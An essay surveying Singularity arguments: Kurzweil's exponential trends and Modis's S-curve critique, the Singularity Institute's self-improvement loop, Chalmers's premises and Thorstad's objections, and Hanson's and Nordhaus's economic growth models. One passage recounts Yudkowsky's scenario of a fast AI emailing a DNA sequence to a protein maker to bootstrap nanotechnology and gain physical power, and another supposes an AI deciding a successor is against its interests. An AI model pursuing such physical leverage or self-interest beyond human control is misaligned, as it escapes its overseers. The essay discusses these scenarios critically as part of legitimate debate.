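Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that growth in nature is never exponential for long. He argues that it follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, like the number of rabbits in a fenced field. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come: dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M), where X is the growth already achieved and M is the ceiling. While X is far below M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential, but it flattens as X approaches M.

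Modis then estimates how much growth is left. Once an S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15% above it, and he thinks nobody could confuse the two after that. So if a trend still looks exponential at the "knee", its ceiling is at least about seven times higher. For American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, he places the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold rise, or fewer than four doublings. Kurzweil's forecast requires thirty doublings between the early 2030s and 2045 alone.

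Kurzweil had already replied to this kind of argument in 2001. He agrees that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one starts when the old one flattens, as had happened at least four times in computing. Modis answers that a series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. Kurzweil also accepts a final limit, set by how much computation matter and energy can support, but he expects nobody to come near it this century.

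Kurzweil and Modis therefore agree that growth eventually levels off, but disagree about how high the ceiling is. Early data can hardly settle this, because growth looks exponential whether a quantity is at a thousandth of its ceiling or a billionth. Modis gets his low ceilings partly from a rule that something below 10% of its final size cannot seriously affect society, which he supports by comparing it to a seedling that a rabbit might eat. I don't think the analogy gives the rule much support. His method can also set a ceiling too low. He held that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

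Modis has a stronger case about the economy as a whole. Kurzweil presents American GDP as exponential, but Modis finds that an S-curve fits the data about three times as well by a standard measure of error. Four successful changes of technology, all in one industry, are also weak evidence for a law under which the next change will arrive on time.

### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

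The way someone chooses events for the list can produce a line like this. Suppose people remember recent events in more detail, so that the list has equal numbers of entries for the last 100 years, the 900 years before that, and the 9,000 years before that. The gaps between events then grow in proportion to the events' age, and the chart shows a straight line whatever the true pace of change was. A historian in 1900 could have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward 1900.

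Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on his choice of events. He combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and they show the same acceleration with some scatter. This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to fit the trend, but not any bias that all the list-makers share. The lists are also not fully independent, since one of them is Modis's average of thirteen others.

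The writer Kevin Drum extended the line on the chart towards the present. Kurzweil called this "utterly invalid", because one cannot extend a graph with two logarithmic axes in that way. He is right, but this also means that the line cannot be used to date anything, so the 2045 date has to depend on the computing trend.

Modis read the milestones as part of an S-curve, and Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he put the peak rate of change at around 1990. He also argued that if the trend were exponential, 2025 alone would need more milestones than the whole twentieth century. No one would claim that 2025 brought that many, but this counts against Modis's exponential more than Kurzweil's. If the rate of progress doubles every decade from 2000, 2025 brings about six years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate, while Kurzweil credits the twentieth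 century with twenty such years.

The computing data are much stronger because, unlike the "milestones", they use a well-defined measure that anybody can check. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was "stacking the deck" with points that fit his curves, Kurzweil replied on the website Edge that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device of 1901 offered better value than the computers of 2001.

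The doubtful step is extending the law from computing to technology in general. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that many technologies have violated the law and that Kurzweil leaves them out. In the 2005 questions and answers, he responds that everything of importance will eventually consist of information technology. If so, the exceptions will matter less over time, but this is another forecast, not evidence for the law.

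### A gradual merger

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with a new way of storing and processing information: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The Singularity begins with the fifth. He expects it to happen in small steps, starting with the neural implants that some patients already have. Later, billions of "nanobots", robots about the size of blood cells, will travel through the brain's capillaries and interact with its neurons. He expects the nonbiological part of a person's thinking to then double in power at least once a year while the biological part stays the same, so that the nonbiological part predominates in the 2030s.

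Kurzweil describes no particular day on which humans hand the world over to machines. He insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human, and even that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This makes Vinge's worry about who will be in charge much weaker, but only because Kurzweil uses the word "human" very broadly.

Kurzweil includes Good's loop, in which machines redesign themselves faster and faster. He uses it to answer an obvious objection to endless acceleration, that people would become too slow to keep it going. In his account, self-improving machines let progress continue to accelerate along the same curve, rather than setting off an explosion as Good described.

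Kurzweil is less consistent about whether the merger is the Singularity itself. In *The Six Epochs*, the Singularity is the "culmination" of the merger. In the questions and answers of the same year, the merger is "just the precursor", and the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) couples the merger with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence". These statements can be reconciled, since a smooth change may look sudden to people who take no part in it. But the 2045 criterion measures only how much computing the world builds, so it could be met without any merger.

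### *The Singularity Is Nearer*

By 2017, Kurzweil had made merging with machines part of his criterion for the Singularity. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that in 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold, by merging with the intelligence we have created". He had given the same date and number in 2005, but at that time the number compared the machine intelligence produced in one year with the intelligence of the whole human race. By 2017 it described an increase in people's own intelligence.

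In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He calls the word "Singularity" a metaphor in the introduction and repeats that rates of change will not become infinite.

The size of the change is now a millionfold, according to an interview about the sequel relayed in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. At the growth rates behind the original calculation, a threshold a thousand times lower should bring the date forward by about five years. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. But the date has stayed the same for two decades, even though the measure that is supposed to determine it has changed.

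## The Singularity Institute's view: the creation of minds that improve themselves

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In the following years its website carried a definition that Sandberg quotes: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Kurzweil's best-known definition mentions human life but not artificial intelligence, while the Institute's does the reverse. The Institute's definition describes a technical event that could in principle happen in one laboratory in one afternoon, and it doesn't mention the economy, the pace of change or the limits of prediction.

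### One mind would be enough

A longer text by the Institute, which a blogger reposted as *What is the Singularity?* (2010), opens with the same line. It lists technologies that might produce the event: artificial intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, genetic engineering and other biological improvements, and brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the brain. The list is much like Vinge's, and the Institute also borrowed his comparison with the centre of a black hole.

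The Institute defined the Singularity by the level of intelligence reached, whether or not the mind improved itself. It wrote that "one mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity", because even a single such mind would make the future unlike the past. Sandberg therefore lists the Institute under "emergence of superintelligence" but puts Yudkowsky, along with Good, under "intelligence explosion". The first can happen without the second. For example, an implant might make one woman far cleverer than any genius in history, and she might spend the rest of her life on chess problems. Under the Institute's definition, this would be a Singularity even if hardly anybody noticed it.

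An ordinary person whose mind ran much faster would not, strictly speaking, be a Singularity either, because speeding up a whole mind doesn't make it smarter. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 150 metres a second, two million times slower than light, and the Institute thought it physically possible to run a mind at least a million times faster than a brain. At a million times the speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the whole period since Socrates would pass in under 22 hours. Walsh makes a similar point against people who expect faster chips to produce an intelligence explosion, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

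The Institute may have had a practical reason to define the word so narrowly. A 2004 blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quotes its description of itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". An organisation with that aim needs something it can build, and smarter-than-human intelligence is at least an engineering goal, unlike "irreversibly transformed" human life.

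### How the loop closes

To get from the technical event to a change in society, the Institute relied on an argument about feedback:

1. Human intelligence produces all human technology.
2. Technology may become able to raise intelligence.
3. Smarter minds would be better at building still smarter minds, so the loop closes and each gain helps to produce the next.
4. The resulting minds would produce technology far beyond anything people could make, and that technology would change the world.

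The clearest case of the loop is a machine that rewrites its own program, but brain implants could also produce it. People with implants could design better ones, which would help them or their successors design the next. The Institute expected the implant version to start more slowly.

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate the subject because the word "intelligence" makes them think of a professor who is good at calculus. He used the word to mean whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, including social skill as well as mathematics. Farming and nuclear weapons followed from that difference.

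The Institute used the same comparison to suggest that the next step up might not need much. Human and chimpanzee DNA is about 98.4% similar, so about 48 million of the 3 billion base pairs in the human genome differ. Each base pair carries two bits, so the difference comes to at most 12 million bytes. That is a small program by modern standards, but a small program can still be hard to write, just as a short proof can take centuries to find.

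To show how a mind inside a computer could affect the physical world, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that thinks enormously faster than people and works out how proteins fold. It emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order. The proteins assemble into a tiny machine that builds further machines, and a few days later the AI has molecular nanotechnology. This scenario describes the social change that the definition leaves out, but it is the weakest part of the case. Several physical steps have to work almost immediately, and the AI's speed of thought would not make a laboratory's reactions run faster.

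Yudkowsky did not claim that the result would be good. He thought of human minds as a small dot in a huge space of possible minds, with "AI" covering everything outside the dot, so the outcome would depend on which kind of mind came first. The AI researcher Omohundro (2007) took up a related question at that year's Singularity Summit in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, using "nature" as in "human nature". The Institute's purpose shifted toward the same concern. Under its later name, MIRI, it described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe if an intelligence explosion ever occurs.

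Yudkowsky compared the loop to a pen balanced on its end, which falls after even a slight tilt because each bit of tilt increases the force that tilts it further. But a loop can also die out. A microphone near a loudspeaker picks up its own sound and sends it round again, and it howls only if the sound comes back louder each time. So whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next.

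### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity*, after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He sets it out in numbered premises and distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least human-level, "AI+" is beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

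1. Unless a "defeater" gets in the way, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.
4. So if no defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument allows much more time than Kurzweil's or Yudkowsky's. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on the research. AI+ might also decide that building a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the research is most likely to stop the process.

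Chalmers defines "defeater" more narrowly than it first appears, because if the word covered anything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be almost empty. He doesn't count diminishing returns, for instance. If AI+ tried as hard as it could and still failed to produce anything much better, premise 3 would be false instead.

He gives two main arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

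Premise 2 depends on whether people produce AI by a method that they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He argues that machine learning is extendible, because researchers could soon improve the learning algorithm.

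Walsh objects that this confuses being good at a task with being able to become better at it. A system can learn to recognise speech without learning anything about how to improve its learning algorithm. Similarly, people can practise a skill, but they find it much harder to become better at learning in general, and scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century.

This distinction is useful, but it weakens premise 2 less than Walsh suggests. In the sentence he quotes, people improve the algorithm, so the system itself needn't know how. The distinction matters more for premise 3, where the machines have to do the designing, because it shows that a narrow system doesn't start the loop, however good it is at its task. A machine that could do all the intellectual work people do could also do AI research, because that is part of the work. It might also have full access to its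 own program, an advantage over people that the Institute had pointed out.

Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, it can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1^n, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

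Chalmers recognizes that "intelligence" may not name a single quantity. He shows that the argument also works for a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Other abilities then explode only if they are linked to that one. Systems that program better might well build systems that are better at science, but nobody knows whether they would build wiser ones or be any better at making peace. This leaves another gap between the technical event and social change, because the ability that explodes might not be the one that social change depends on.

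### Whether each gain makes the next one harder

The main objection is that the proportionality thesis may be false. Hanson made a version of this objection against Vinge in 1998, and Chalmers regards it as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. The table shows how much depends on the thesis, with every row starting from a gain of 10%.

| Gains in successive generations | Generations needed to double intelligence | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
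|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 8 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | about 620 | more than 10^19 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (each half the one before) | never | never |

In the last row, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. In the middle row, it has no ceiling but grows too slowly to reach superintelligence in any practical amount of time. The two rows are indistinguishable after two generations.

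Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He says that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability can have an enormous effect. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

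In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is far too little evidence. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is meant to follow. He points out that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so his case can't show that returns stay high over many generations. The case also confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing them. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

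Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but a doubling took eighteen times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. Thorstad argues that better researchers can't escape this, because the discoveries that remain are harder to make.

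The Institute offered a partial answer from biology. It saw no sign that each rise in intelligence was harder for evolution to produce than the last, and thought that the intervals between major developments in human evolution had, if anything, grown shorter. This evidence is relevant because natural selection did not become more intelligent along the way, so any rise in difficulty should have slowed it down. But the record ends with human beings, so it doesn't show how hard the next step is. The intervals may also seem shorter partly because people know more about the recent past, a problem that also affects Kurzweil's milestones.

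Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in performance, citing the ratings of chess programs as one example. The example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Chalmers had warned that rescaling a measure of intelligence could make his argument fail, and whether an objection succeeds can also depend on the scale. Thorstad's other examples, such as weather prediction, don't depend on the chess scale.

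Thorstad examines an equation that Bostrom offers for the dispute, in which the rate at which intelligence rises equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. Bostrom based his case for falling difficulty on the idea that computers had improved at a regular pace with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad's figure for chip research shows that the effort was far from constant.

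Yet the same figure can also be used to argue that an explosion is possible. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. The number of human researchers doesn't grow when chips improve. But if programs did all the research, and chips with twice as many transistors could run twice as many of them, or the same number twice as fast, each doubling would provide 100% more effort for a task that was 14% harder. It would therefore take about 57% as long as the last. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total. Some other limit would stop the process before then, but harder ideas alone would not prevent an explosion.

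Economic models point to the same conclusion. In one that Sandberg reviews, new technology depends on existing technology and on capital such as machines. Together, these can cause explosive growth even if neither could alone and the number of people is fixed. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if people can copy "mental capital", as they could with AI. The fishing argument shows that the loop needs a rapidly growing supply of researchers, but it doesn't settle the matter, because AI is the one kind of researcher whose numbers might grow quickly enough.

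Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, since the calculation assumed that programs do everything. If a process has ten parts that take equally long, and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip research needs factories, rare materials and large amounts of energy, which do not become available sooner just because the designers work faster. Software research has fewer physical requirements, but researchers still have to run experiments on a limited number of computers.

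Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. World population had been growing hyperbolically, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The growth rate fell within a generation or so. He thinks that anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude needs to explain why its growth would not slow down in the same way. That is reasonable, although it supports doubt about an intelligence explosion more than confidence that it won't happen.

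Part of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every improvement had come from people's hard work. By 2026 AI systems were writing code used to develop new AI systems, so machines already do some of the work of improving AI. But automating programming speeds up research only to a limited extent. If programming takes half the time of a research project and a machine does it instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast, and the next machine can't save that time again.

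A clearer sign would be equal improvements arriving at ever shorter intervals while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. Companies have been increasing both, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the loop and how much from spending.

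## Hanson's view: a jump in the growth rate of the economy

Robin Hanson defines a singularity by how society changes, whereas the Singularity Institute defined it by what a mind can do and had to argue separately that society would change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he describes a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", with uneven and very rapid change afterwards, and he measures the departure by how long the world economy takes to double. By that measure, farming and industry each brought a singularity, so the next would be at least the third.

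After years of criticising Vinge's version, Hanson (2000) told an email list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that he now basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. He was also less certain than the magazine article suggests. The article opens with him expecting another such break, but he wrote on his blog that his last draft had only said one "may follow".

### Three economies and their doubling times

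Hanson has only population figures for the roughly two million years of foraging. The population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, which is between eight and nine doublings, so each took nearly a quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. Hanson calls each of these periods a growth mode. He can compare population in the early modes with output in the latest one because most people used to live near subsistence, so a more productive economy increased the population rather than people's incomes.

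Growth within a mode is steady. Hanson cites figures for 1950 to 2003 in which world output grew at a fairly constant rate despite enormous technical change, and no single technology had much visible effect on that rate. Kurzweil, by contrast, describes progress as ever-accelerating. Hanson attributes the steadiness to an economy having so many parts that improving any one of them does little for the whole.

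Very rarely, an innovation changes the growth rate itself. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than the old economy had needed to double. The graph of output therefore curves sharply but has no corner, so even this version has no singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Hanson suggests that nobody switched earlier because a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

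### The next doubling time

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson assumes that the next jump would be of similar size and concludes that the economy would then double in "a week to a month". But the economy now doubles in about 15 years, or 5,480 days, and dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives 22 and 91 days, so the range should be three weeks to three months.

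The published range is consistent with a different starting point. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In the May 2000 version, his preferred curve gives the industrial growth mode a doubling time of 6.3 years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the preferred model | Speed compared with the mode before |
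|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | unknown |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the model's doubling time for industry. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explains that in this model the transition from farming to industry is not over, and growth is still approaching its full industrial rate. The model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and a = 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farming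 as well as replacing it.

The model puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates, between 5% and 6% a year. Actual world growth has been around 3% a year since the article appeared, so the predicted approach to a six-year doubling time isn't visible.

Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials. It fits almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%, but it allows the next doubling time to be anything from 18 days to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century and the preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold. So the forecast of a few weeks comes largely from the choice of curve, and the curve he chose did worse on the one test he ran. In an early message,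 *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had given a range of one month to four years, which seems about as much as the data can support. By December, in the abstract of Hanson (2000), he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a very fast new mode.

The date is even less certain. The foraging economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy seven times before the next mode took over, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008. By that comparison, a transition is overdue. Hanson expects that if the industrial economy instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode will arrive by around 2075.

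The jump might come with little warning. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new growth mode first shows in 2041, when the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Any statistician would dismiss that as noise, but within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

### Why copies of ordinary minds would be enough

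Most inventions can't produce such a jump, because each affects only a small part of the economy. Hanson's example is advanced nanotechnology, which would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output at the time. Human labour is a much larger part of the economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly.

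Hanson thought the most likely way to replace that labour within a century was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model would be no smarter than that person. But the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy only thousands. A firm could train a few machines intensively and then copy the best of them.

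He gives three reasons why growth would speed up:

- Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The price of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would fall at that speed too.
- A larger and faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on improving them, so they improve faster.

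Hanson's jump in growth doesn't require a superhuman mind, or even machines that become more intelligent over time. The growth can come from having more workers rather than more intelligent ones, so Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is a much weaker objection to Hanson's view than to the Institute's loop.

The mechanism doesn't obviously lead to doubling times of weeks, though. Sandberg reports that Hanson's formal model of growth with machine intelligence gave doubling times of months. Only the third reason could shorten that to weeks, and Hanson doesn't quantify it in the article.

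### What happens to wages

Hanson compares the economy to a landscape in which the tasks best suited to people are on high ground and those best suited to machines are under water. As machines get cheaper or better, the water rises. This puts some people out of work, but it also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for instance, raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses.

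But suppose the land includes a wide plateau, where many jobs need about the same level of ability. If machines were just below that level, a small improvement would flood the plateau. Emulations would produce such a plateau because their relative abilities would be close to those of people. Wages could still rise on any remaining peaks, such as personal service for rich clients who want a human. If the water covered everything, most people could no longer live on their wages.

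The machines' numbers would grow even faster than the economy, and competition would push their pay down too, to the cost of a little space, power and spare parts.

Hanson expects people to live on income from property instead of wages, since the returns on capital would be about as high as the growth rate. If the economy doubled every month, an investor with $1,000 would have about $4 million after a year, but someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) questions whether investment income could make up for lost wages and allow people to keep buying what the economy produces. Production could probably continue even if they couldn't, because the owners of machines would buy more machines. Hanson's optimistic conclusion depends on ordinary people keeping a constant fraction of capital, and his growth model gives no reason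 why they would.

### Models in which growth becomes infinite

Nothing becomes infinite in Hanson's account, unlike in some other growth models. The most quoted of these is the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and technology. Sandberg sets out its two main equations. Output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the population less than doubles output. Technology grows as dA/dt = BLA, because a larger population has more inventors and each invention builds on earlier ones. Kremer also assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level.

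The equations combine as follows:

1. If output per person is fixed, population is always as large as technology allows, which makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α).
2. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore (1−α)/α times that of technology.
3. Technology's percentage growth rate is BL, from the second equation.
4. So population grows at the rate dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]L², in proportion to its own square.

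This is the hyperbolic growth described in the first section. It implies that population becomes infinite after 1/g years, where g is its present growth rate. At 1.5% a year, that takes about 67 years. This rule helps to explain the 1960 forecast of infinite population mentioned in the last section. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of figures and predicted that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026.

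Kremer found that the growth rate had historically been proportional to population, as his model implies, but population left this hyperbolic path around 1970. By 2026 there were a little over eight billion people, and their number was growing by less than 1% a year. The model's assumption about subsistence had failed. People became richer and had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to proportionately more inventors.

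As the first section explained, modellers generally take the date at which a growth curve reaches infinity as a sign that the present pattern must end. Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population and financial data and argued that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", like the critical point at which a material changes phase. Population did enter a new regime, but it was one of slower growth.

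Sandberg also reviews a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which machines take the place of the missing inventors. Machines join the community of computer scientists, and a larger community makes computing power per dollar double sooner, so the same spending buys more machines. Once machines are nearly as good as people, the community becomes infinite within a few decades at most. This takes less than five years if spending initially adds the equivalent of the whole human community each year, and between 21 and 22 years if it adds only 1% a year. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

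### Few transitions and poor early data

Hanson's forecast relies on even less data than these models. He has two past transitions, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode, though brain size is not an economic quantity. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks how anyone can assume that two "phase shifts" belong to a series that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil, who writes about economic growth and AI, replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either. That is fair, but it is a better reason to keep an open mind about a jump than to expect one of any particular size.

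For the earliest mode, Hanson uses only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people around two million BC, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The paper he took them from concluded only that genetic evidence could not rule out exponential growth, not that such growth had occurred. Even if the numbers are right, foragers may have multiplied because they spread into empty continents, not because they became more productive. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data for the animal, foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor".

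*A note on historical economic growth* points out that the modern burst of growth could come from either a new mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson compared his own curves with a hyperbola, which represents continuous acceleration. The best-fitting hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far worse than his curves. However, his curves have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two, so his were bound to fit more closely. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, deals systematically with how to measure a good fit, and names Kremer as the exception.

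Recent history is more informative. If growth accelerated continuously, it should have been faster after 1960, but it wasn't. Hanson's theory predicts steady growth within a growth mode, which matches the record since 1950. But the theory would also fit another fifty years of steady growth, whether or not a jump followed in anyone's lifetime, so it is hard to refute in the meantime.

### Nordhaus's tests

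The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) defines the Singularity as a boundary that information technology and AI might cross, after which economic growth rises sharply. The work later appeared in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021).

Nordhaus argues that progress in computing alone doesn't determine whether economic growth will jump. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but the economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones. The effect on growth depends on how easily people and firms can replace other things with information, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, information takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, and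 the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference.

Suppose an economy makes only two goods: information, where productivity rises by 50% a year, and handicrafts, where it rises by 1%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, people spend a growing share of their income on handicrafts, and economic growth falls towards 1% a year. Growth rises towards 50% if the elasticity is above 1. According to Nordhaus, a Singularity in the sense of a growth rate that rises without limit can happen only if information also readily substitutes for other inputs in production.

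He tested the consumer side with American data on 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories with rising prices tended to take a larger share of spending, which suggests an elasticity below 1. On the production side, he simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more effective every year. Growth in this economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

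According to Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, the model makes six predictions about the direction of measurable trends, and the best estimates contradict four of them. For example, the model predicts that productivity growth will speed up, but *Are we approaching the singularity?* notes that it has been slowing. The model also predicts that capital's share of income will approach 100%. The two successful predictions imply that growth won't exceed 20% a year for a century or more. Hanson accepted the result and praised the method, but added that other economic models of a singularity are possible.

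Hanson's landscape metaphor suggests why Nordhaus's tests might miss a coming jump. Nordhaus measured how well machines replaced people during decades when machines could do only a small part of human work. If many jobs need about the same level of ability, as on the landscape's plateau, substitution could look weak until shortly before machines reach that level and then become strong within a few years. The tests are therefore good evidence against a gradual approach to the Singularity but much weaker evidence against a sudden one.

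### Explosive growth from AI

More recently, economists have often written of "explosive growth", usually meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in 2.6 years, much longer than the weeks Hanson describes. The main argument is that AI could restore the feedback loop that ended when people began to have fewer children. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that if capital can do the work of labour, more capital produces more output, which can be invested in still more capital. Faster growth would then not depend on people having more children.

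The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models sit on a knife edge. Suppose that output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital, and that people reinvest a fixed share of output. If α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns make growth fade. If α is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This is correct, but only steady exponential growth requires an exact value, α = 1, while explosive growth occurs at any value above 1. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but no particular reason to expect growth to fade.

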